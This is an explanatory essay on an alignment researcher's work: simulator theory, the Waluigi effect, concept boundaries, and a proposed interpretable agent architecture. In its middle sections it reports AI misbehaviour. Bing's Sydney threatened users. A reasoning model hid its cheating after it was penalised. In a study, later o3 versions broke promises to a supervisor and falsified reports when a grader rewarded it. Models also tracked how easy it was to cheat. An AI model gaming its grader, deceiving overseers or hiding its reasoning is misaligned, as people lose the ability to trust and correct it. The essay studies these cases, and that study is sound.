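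That could change during training, and Kralisch leaves open whether it will. He wonders if a "consequentialist reasoner", a part that chooses actions by their expected results, might form inside the simulator. Such a part could help the model predict text, and training would then strengthen it along with whatever preferences it had. He stresses that a model doesn't necessarily want to predict the next word just because training selects for models that are good at it. Bereska and Gavves, who also treat prediction-trained models as simulators, expect that agents could emerge in them by accident, or that developers could create them deliberately through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of for matching a text.

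### Which character is speaking?

Kralisch told Petillo that neither the oracle nor the agent describes chatbots well. The oracle is an older picture of AI as a neutral system that gives the best answer it can to any question. Chatbots, however, have stylistic quirks and apparent preferences, and they may answer better when the user says "please". As for the agent, a character in a story may have goals and pursue them competently, but the model drops the character if the user asks for something else.

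In Kralisch's view, the text so far is evidence about who is speaking. At the start of a chat, many characters could plausibly give the next reply. Each message narrows the range, and the chatbot's own replies narrow it most. He therefore advises users to supply evidence that they are talking to a character who would do what they want, rather than try to persuade the current one.

This also affects what the chatbot seems able to do. As Kralisch remembered it, people discovered three years after GPT-3 came out that it could play chess at a rating of around 1,800, a strong club player's level, but only if they wrote the moves in the notation of tournament records. If they asked an assistant character for a game, it soon lost track of the board and suggested illegal moves.

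### Sydney and the Waluigi effect

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing that used an early version of GPT-4. Its secret name was Sydney, and it responded angrily when users mentioned the name. It also threatened users and argued that they were wrong about plain facts. Kralisch suggests that the hidden instructions may have been partly to blame. Companies often begin a chat with rules that the user can't see, telling the chatbot to be helpful and to avoid certain subjects. But a character who needs strict rules may be one who would misbehave without them, so the rules are also evidence that the character is rebellious. This is only one theory, since outsiders didn't know how Microsoft had trained the system.

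The Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi, is a more general version of the idea. In fiction, villains pretend to be good much more often than good characters pretend to be villains. Kralisch argues that a helpful assistant can therefore always turn out to have been acting, while a character who has revealed bad intentions can't easily go back, so the rebel will tend to appear given enough time.

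Accumulating evidence isn't enough to produce this result. If there is a 10% chance that the assistant is a secret rebel, and a rebel would give itself away in 5% of its replies, then 50 helpful replies lower that chance to below 1%. For the rebel to become almost inevitable, each reply must carry a new risk of a plot twist, and the change must be irreversible. Fiction has plenty of twists, but it also has reformed villains. When Petillo asked whether one could win over a Waluigi by talking to it, Kralisch thought it might work, though people would have to compromise with the system.

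Kralisch said the effect was not particularly well studied, and he noted that a user who looks for a hidden rebel may cause the model to write one. He was somewhat reassured that fictional villains are rarely competent in ways that would work in the real world. But AI assistants are a new kind of character, so he didn't know what an evil one could plausibly do.

### How safe language models looked in 2024

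In the 2024 interview, Kralisch considered language models a safer path than the one he had expected. He had worried that developers would train agents in more and more general games, where the agents would have little reason to learn everyday human morality. Language models have common sense, and most of the characters they simulate resemble fairly decent people. The underlying simulator seemed to have no preference about what it simulated.

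He was careful about that last point, because a model might have preferences and be hiding them until it is more capable, although he had seen no clear evidence of this. He also worried that a character might realise it is in a simulation and learn to steer the text for its own ends. He put his chance of doom at certainly over 10% and "maybe" 30%, especially if companies keep racing each other. Catastrophe had seemed closer to inevitable to him before language models, but he still wanted a pause or a slowdown.

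### Imitating a grandmaster or trying to win

Near the end of the interview, Petillo asked what is "ultimately driving the bus", and Kralisch replied that it is often impossible to say where the causes in a complex system begin. Petillo returned to the question at AI Safety Camp in 2025 with Sean Herrington, Spencer Ames, Adebayo Mubarak and a writer who signs as Cancus. Their six LessWrong posts make up the sequence *Simulators vs Agents* (2025), which begins with "Agents, Tools, and Simulators". Kralisch helps organise the camp, but his name isn't on any of the posts.

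The second post, *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, rates the potential for misalignment as high in agents and mild to moderate in simulators, and argues that tools shift the danger to whoever uses them. The team gives the example of an AI that trades stocks. If it is mainly an agent, a penalty for insider trading may just teach it to avoid detection. If it mainly simulates a decent trader, it will usually resist the temptation but may give in under enough pressure, as a person might.

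A reader objected that people have their own goals, so a simulated person isn't aligned with the user either. The reply conceded this and said the team had meant only that simulators are less likely to pursue some alien goal without limit.

Under the first post, a reader questioned the contrast between simulators and agents, arguing that people are agents and wrote the training data, so a language model simply simulates a distribution of agents. The authors answered by comparing two chess networks, one that learns to imitate grandmasters and one that learns by reinforcement to win. Both seem to be trying to win, but the first will copy a mistake that a grandmaster would probably make, while the second always looks for the winning move. The authors argued that reinforcement learning after the initial training makes language models more like the second network, with an agent using the output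 of a simulator. The reader later decided that the disagreement was mostly about terminology.

The example improves on Kralisch's account because it suggests a test. People can look for cases where imitation and success require different behaviour, and see which behaviour the model produces.

### What reinforcement learning does to the hope

The team also awarded points to each side based on four experiments, which they admitted choosing arbitrarily. The best support for the character view came from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code. The model then praised Hitler and encouraged self-harm in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Presenting the examples as educational weakened the effect. This is hard to explain if the model only learned a narrow habit or goal, but it makes sense if the examples were evidence about what sort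 of character writes such code. In an experiment that supported the other side, researchers penalised a reasoning model for thinking openly about cheating, and it went on cheating but hid its reasoning. The final score was 11 points each.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) provides stronger evidence about reinforcement learning. It studies four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. It examines whether the model was trying to do what people wanted or what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) would reward. The two usually lead to the same behaviour.

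To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

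They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could only finish its task by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. OpenAI never released these versions, and the researchers had planted the beliefs, so the numbers don't measure how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 tracks how easy it is to cheat in its training environments, often without stating this in its output.

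One could still describe the late version of o3 as a character, perhaps an ambitious employee who does whatever the examiner rewards, so the results don't refute simulator theory. But they weaken the hope Kralisch drew from it, because a considerate person's promise shouldn't depend so heavily on who is marking the work. He partly anticipated this in 2024, when he worried that people would optimise models purely for output quality, regardless of what agents resulted. He was thinking of people who modify open-source models, but o3 came from a leading company.

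## Concept boundaries and a proposed interpretable architecture

If a model's honesty depends on who is evaluating it, it would help to look inside it and see what it is trying to do. Kralisch's most ambitious proposal, the Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture (PSCA), is a design for an agent meant to make this easy. The agent's concepts, current situation and goal all belong to graphs that people can read. The graphs will only be readable if they divide the world into sensible pieces, and Kralisch has a separate idea about how to do that.

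### Where one thing ends and another begins

In *Referential Containment*, Kralisch asks how to describe a system with many parts as a system with fewer. He treats the system as a graph whose nodes are pieces of information and whose edges are the causal relationships between them. A line dividing the graph in two should cross as few edges as possible. Most relationships then stay inside one piece, and explaining how the pieces affect each other takes the fewest words. He adds that crossing some kinds of edges might be worse than crossing others.

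Kralisch uses the example of an apple, whose parts move together, so people naturally see it as one object. If someone cuts it in half, the halves can move separately, and it becomes easier to think of them as two objects. They still aren't independent, because they rarely end up more than a few metres apart before someone eats them. Location is only one of the relationships that can matter. A grocer may treat a whole crate of apples as one item, while a parent dividing an apple between two children may treat each half as an item. Kralisch says that there are usually too many relationships to track, and that the choice of which to count is "functional and subjective".

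The choice of concept boundaries isn't completely free. If a room contains four clear clusters, someone with attention to spare gains little by inventing a fifth object and does better to study how the four are related or to divide one of them further. Kralisch imagines zooming out from a graph until groups of nodes combine into single nodes and their edges merge. The order in which the nodes combine would give a hierarchy of concepts, though he suspects one hierarchy may not be enough.

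Taken literally, the fewest-edges rule can give silly answers. Suppose a graph contains two triangles, a-b-c and d-e-f, joined by the edges c-d and b-e, and a seventh node, g, connected only to f. It seems natural to separate the triangles, but that cuts two edges. Separating g cuts only one, so the rule makes g one object and everything else the other. It would likewise divide an apple tree into a single apple and the rest of the tree, rather than into its main parts.

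The computer scientists Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik dealt with this problem when they were dividing images into regions. Their normalised cut compares the edges crossed with the size of each side:

Ncut(*A*, *B*) = cut(*A*, *B*) / vol(*A*) + cut(*A*, *B*) / vol(*B*).

Here cut(*A*, *B*) is the number of edges between the two sides, and vol(*A*) is the total degree of side *A*, the sum of the number of edges at each of its nodes. A lower score is better. Separating the triangles scores 2/8 + 2/10 = 0.45, and cutting off g scores 1/1 + 1/17 = 1.06. No other division of this graph scores below 0.45. Kralisch could adopt a measure like this and keep the rest of his idea. Giving edges different weights wouldn't be enough, because the only reason to give the edge to g a high weight is to avoid cutting off g.

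Kralisch also describes two ways for an agent to reduce the information it has to handle. He calls the first "computational reducibility", a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, and uses it to mean finding a smaller description that keeps all, or perhaps 95%, of the information in a larger one. Someone heating a room can track one temperature and ignore the motion of individual molecules. The second is "relevance realization", a term he takes from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke for the ability to tell what matters for a particular agent and goal. A person crossing the road needs to know an approaching car's speed and can ignore its colour, but a witness to a robbery might need the colour.

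He warns that he may not be using either term quite as its author does, and leaves readers to work out how the two filters relate to referential containment. A plausible answer is that relevance determines which edges to count. Once the agent has made a cut that crosses few of those edges, it can replace each piece with a simpler description and lose little.

### Would another mind draw the same lines?

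An agent would be easier for people to interpret if it arrived at the concepts they already use. A hypothesis from the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives some reason to expect this. Sohaib Imran, a member of Kralisch's AI Safety Camp team, summarises it in *Inherently Interpretable Architectures* as the claim that sufficiently advanced agents tend to form similar abstractions of the world. One of Wentworth's examples is a gas. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles contain all the information anyone can use to predict it, because chaotic collisions wipe out the rest. Wentworth argues that this is a fact about the gas and would hold for any observer, including an alien.

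He calls a summary of this kind a natural latent. It must be possible to work it out from any single part of the system, and someone who knows it must learn almost nothing more about one part by looking at another. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times. Either half of the flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points, and anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second thousand flips from the first thousand. The bias is therefore, to a good approximation, a natural latent.

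Kralisch gives the observer a larger role. In the comments, he asks whether people who forgot all their medical knowledge would rediscover the same branches of medicine. He expects treatments to fall into clusters, but thinks the useful divisions would also depend on how many people there are to train and how much one mind can hold. For example, a country with one doctor per village has little use for a specialty in hand surgery.

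A critic of Wentworth's hypothesis objected in 2026 that even in the gas example, an observer must first decide which microscopic differences to ignore. The critic accepts the mathematics of natural latents but argues that AI systems may learn similar concepts mainly because they learn from the same human photographs and texts, and that physics uses different theories at different scales, which don't always fit together smoothly. This objection matters less to Kralisch at first, because his agent would grow up in a virtual world designed by people, so he only needs similar surroundings to produce similar concepts. He would need something closer to Wentworth's claim if the agent later began to study things for which people have no concepts.

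Another reader asked whether referential containment resembles principal component analysis (PCA) in genomics. PCA takes data with many measurements and finds the few combinations of them that vary most. When geneticists apply it to people's DNA, the result often looks like a rough map of where their ancestors lived. Kralisch said he wasn't very familiar with PCA. As he understood it, PCA works on lists of numbers and looks for variation, while he wants to find self-contained chunks of a graph and to break concepts apart again when zooming in. He attached a comparison written by Claude 3 and warned that Claude tends to be encouraging and might overrate his idea. The reader's suggestion was better than this exchange implies, because a good normalised cut is usually found by computing eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, and PCA computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data.

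### The Prop-room and the Stage

In *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, Kralisch applies these ideas about concepts to the design of a whole agent, PSCA. It is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit symbols. He models it on the scene simulator that he thinks brains contain.

The Prop-room stores the agent's general concepts in a large hypergraph, a graph whose edges can each join any number of nodes instead of just two. For example, one edge could connect a monkey, a stick and the banana the monkey is trying to reach. Kralisch chose hypergraphs because they can represent any algorithm and are fairly easy to read. The Prop-room holds a general concept of a tree, which the agent adjusts for oaks or pines, but it doesn't store any particular tree. It also holds concepts such as forces, numbers and incentives.

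The Stage is a smaller hypergraph that represents the current scene. The agent fills it with copies of concepts from the Prop-room, then uses constraint satisfaction to find values for the unknowns that fit with everything else. A Sudoku player does this when she works out that only a 7 can go in a certain square. In PSCA the constraints are softer, and nodes with fairly certain values narrow down the values of uncertain ones.

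Kralisch mentions an agent that wants something to eat and can see a piece of fruit. A full cycle might go like this:

1. The agent's sensors pick up a round red patch. It searches the Prop-room for a match and finds "fruit". If nothing had been close enough, it would have created a new entry and connected it to concepts it already had.
2. It copies the fruit onto the Stage, including its position and ripeness, because these matter to a hungry agent. It loads a nearby bush simply as an obstacle. The scene also depends on what the agent predicted a moment ago, on its objective, and on how much space and time it is considering.
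3. It settles the uncertain nodes. The fruit is certainly red, so it is probably ripe. The objective is part of the scene too, and "find something to eat" becomes "go to that fruit". Together with the position of the bush, this makes a step to the left the most likely next action.
4. It predicts the next scene, in which it has stepped left and the fruit is closer. Because the prediction includes its own step, it takes the step.
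5. It compares the prediction with what its sensors report. If the fruit turns out to be a painted stone, the agent weakens the connection between being round and red and being edible.

Kralisch expects each new scene to come mostly from prediction, with perception mainly correcting it. Stages can also be nested, so that a slow one covering the whole afternoon provides the context for quick ones that control single steps. He also wants the agent to distinguish improbable scenes from implausible ones. Ripe fruit in winter is improbable, but fruit hovering above the ground is implausible because it contradicts things the agent is sure of.

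The fourth step needs more explanation than Kralisch gives it. An agent that acts on its predictions can make many of them come true, including the prediction that it will sit still and starve. The objective therefore has to be strong enough to make sitting still an unlikely prediction. Kralisch says predictions needn't be the only influence on the action, but he doesn't work out what the others would be.

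If the design works, someone who pauses the agent can find "go to that fruit" on the Stage, see what the agent is trying to do, and edit its goals. Kralisch imagines a node for expected performance, connected to three objectives by edges that show how much each one counts. Researchers could first reward the agent for feeding itself and later cut the edge to that objective. The agent would still know how to find food, but would only do so when food helped with something else.

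### Memory and upbringing

The agent needs a separate memory for particular things, such as maps, unusual objects and scenes that would take too long to rebuild. In his July 2024 conversation with Claude, Kralisch gives the example of an orchard. The Prop-room contains the concepts of an orchard and its types of tree, but a particular orchard's layout and the care each tree needs belong in memory. The agent can leave out of memory whatever the Stage could easily fill in, so an agent with a better simulator needs to store less.

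Kralisch wants the agent to grow up in a virtual world that gradually becomes harder. Later versions of the agent might live on an island, where they build shelters and plan routes between food sources. Kralisch describes a plan as a very abstract action that the agent hasn't fully specified yet. Its goals for the year limit what it should do this week, but what it can do in a day also limits the plan for the year, so the agent adjusts both until they fit.

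He thinks designing this world may be the hardest part of the research. A well-designed world would teach general concepts early, rather than tricks that only work on the first few levels. *Intro to Ontogenetic Curriculum*, by a member of the camp team, draws on human development and proposes a map of how people acquire values, concepts and skills.

An agent can make its model of a place more useful either by improving the model or by changing the place to fit it. In the conversation with Claude, Kralisch also worries that an agent in a world too simple for its abilities may develop a strong habit of reshaping its surroundings before it understands them.

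Elsewhere in the conversation, Kralisch suggests that the prototype run two Stages in parallel, one using the best current guess about how much detail each thing needs while the other tries alternatives. He also proposes keeping scenes in memory according to how often the agent visits them. But he admits that he hasn't specified how the Prop-room learns, and that he doesn't know how best to encode even basic relations, such as the distance between two objects.

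### Solving alignment in a small world

Kralisch doesn't think people can strictly control a superintelligence. He would rather find out what alignment means in the simplest world where the concept makes sense, and then extend the solution to more complicated worlds. He thinks a world can become more complicated in four ways, and asks readers whether he has missed any.

Imagine an agent that helps one villager gather berries. It should be useful without taking over her life, so it has to balance what Kralisch calls "helpfulness" and "non-interference". Each kind of change makes this harder in its own way:

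| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| The rules change | Berries begin to rot after a day |
| A new level of detail appears | The agent can now see the mould that makes the villager ill |
| A new element appears | A trader arrives and offers her tools for berries |
| There is more of the same | Fifty more villagers move in |

If researchers knew how to update the two objectives after every such change, they could in principle move in small steps from the virtual world towards the real one. Kralisch stresses this condition by writing "if" in capitals. Even if it were met, he says only that he would feel "much better" about training an aligned AI of roughly human ability, or slightly above it, and asking it how to proceed.

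There is no clear reason to expect alignment to survive each step, and even adding more of the same kind of thing, such as more villagers, can create a new kind of problem. Suppose three villagers rank a well, a fence and a granary. The first ranks them well, fence, granary; the second fence, granary, well; and the third granary, well, fence. Two of the three prefer the well to the fence, two prefer the fence to the granary, and two prefer the granary to the well, so each project loses to another by majority vote. This can't happen with a single villager's ranking, so an agent that had learned to do what one villager wants would need a new concept of helping to serve all three.

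In the June 2023 team post, Kralisch applies his cycle of prediction and testing in a way that might catch such failures. Researchers start with a small system they definitely understand, enlarge it slightly before each test, and take smaller steps as it approaches human ability. This limits how far the system can grow beyond what they understand, but they could correctly predict that an agent will learn to trade berries and still be wrong about why.

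### Can people read the graph?

Kralisch wants to build perception by hand only at first, and expects the mature agent to use neural networks for it. If one of them labels a painted stone "fruit", everything on the Stage may look reasonable and still be wrong. He hopes to limit this problem by having the network translate its input into a simple language of objects and movements, with features like colour and size. He also suggests that a mature agent could help upgrade its own perception. That might make it more capable, but it would be changing the part of itself that people understand least.

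The labels in the Prop-room could also become misleading. Kralisch says that a concept there has meaning only through its connections to other concepts. The agent may change those connections each time it learns something, so a node that researchers labeled "helping" at the start might mean "whatever stops the villager complaining" after a year in the virtual world. Researchers would have to keep testing what each node does.

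The subtitle of *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-Hoc Interpretability for High-Stakes Domains* (2023) describes transparency as "necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility". Johnnie Pascalidis, another member of Kralisch's team, illustrates a similar distinction with an example from philosophy. A father tells his son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The son knows the cause but doesn't understand how wiring can start a fire. Similarly, someone who follows a chain of ten thousand nodes to an agent's decision may know what led to the decision without understanding how.

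While working on a prototype, Imran found a more technical problem, which he explains in *AISC 2023, Progress Report for March*. An edge in a hypergraph is only a set of nodes, so it gives the agent no way to place a new object between two familiar ones, such as a fruit halfway between an orange and a lemon. Imran considered representing concepts as regions in a space, where distances have meaning. But neural networks already represent things in much this way, and people find those spaces hard to read. Kralisch still used hypergraphs in his 2024 post and planned to evaluate them in practice.

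### From the camp to a prototype

Kralisch proposed the architecture, but several of the arguments for it came from his teammates, whose initials mark their parts of the June 2023 post. Kralisch wrote about research method and about neuro-symbolic systems, in which he thinks researchers can more easily track the effects of a change. Pascalidis argued for separate modules and for "direct access". If the agent does all its thinking in a readable graph, any plan to deceive people must appear there, and nobody has to rely on another AI to translate. Imran wrote about abstraction.

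David Liu worked mainly on positive attractors, the other half of the project. In the March report, he describes them as a vaccine against bad behaviour rather than an antidote. One example is a preference about preferences, like a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. An AI with a similar wish not to exploit loopholes might resist exploiting any it found. By the end of the camp, the team saw promise in this idea but worried that it could encourage less careful research.

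Anton Zheltoukhov, who coordinated the team, asked what they could code in a weekend. He suggested a very simple Prop-room in a grid world with a few objects, or three labyrinths with different rules. A year later, Kralisch was still aiming to build a small Stage and Prop-room that worked in two-dimensional games or a simplified Minecraft. He wrote that he was already working on it, but it was "not my most efficient activity". His conversation with Claude went on to pseudocode, which he didn't publish. No prototype or test result appears to be public.

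The four team posts attracted little discussion. Kralisch's post list on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, shows no comments on any of them and scores of 4 to 14 points. The 2024 post did somewhat better. One reader thought it mostly described human cognition and asked where the emphasis on constraint satisfaction came from. Kralisch answered that it followed from thinking in causal graphs, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had partly inspired. He was also looking for a natural path of development that would give a growing mind no reason to work around its designers' decisions.

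Another reader believed that human reasoning consists largely of finding constraints and then satisfying them. On this view, AI systems that combine neural networks with search only use brute force, and the reader doubted that language models plus search would lead to AGI. Someone who replied shared this doubt but pointed out that a user can put the constraints into a prompt and get an answer that satisfies them.

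The doubt looks much weaker in late 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the tasks that models can complete by how long they take a skilled person, and that length has grown rapidly. The models evidently cope with long chains of constraints, though this growth doesn't show that they reason as people do.

Progress in language models has also greatly raised the standard for PSCA. Zheltoukhov wrote in 2023 that the architecture didn't have to compete with mainstream systems, but had to be capable enough for its lessons to carry over to them. On the other hand, the team had concluded that the approach was limited mainly by the time it takes, and would become more relevant if machines could safely do some of the manual work of scaling it up. Coding agents could now build the weekend experiment that Zheltoukhov described. Kralisch himself wrote at the start that he didn't "strongly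 expect this to work", but couldn't yet see where it had to fail.
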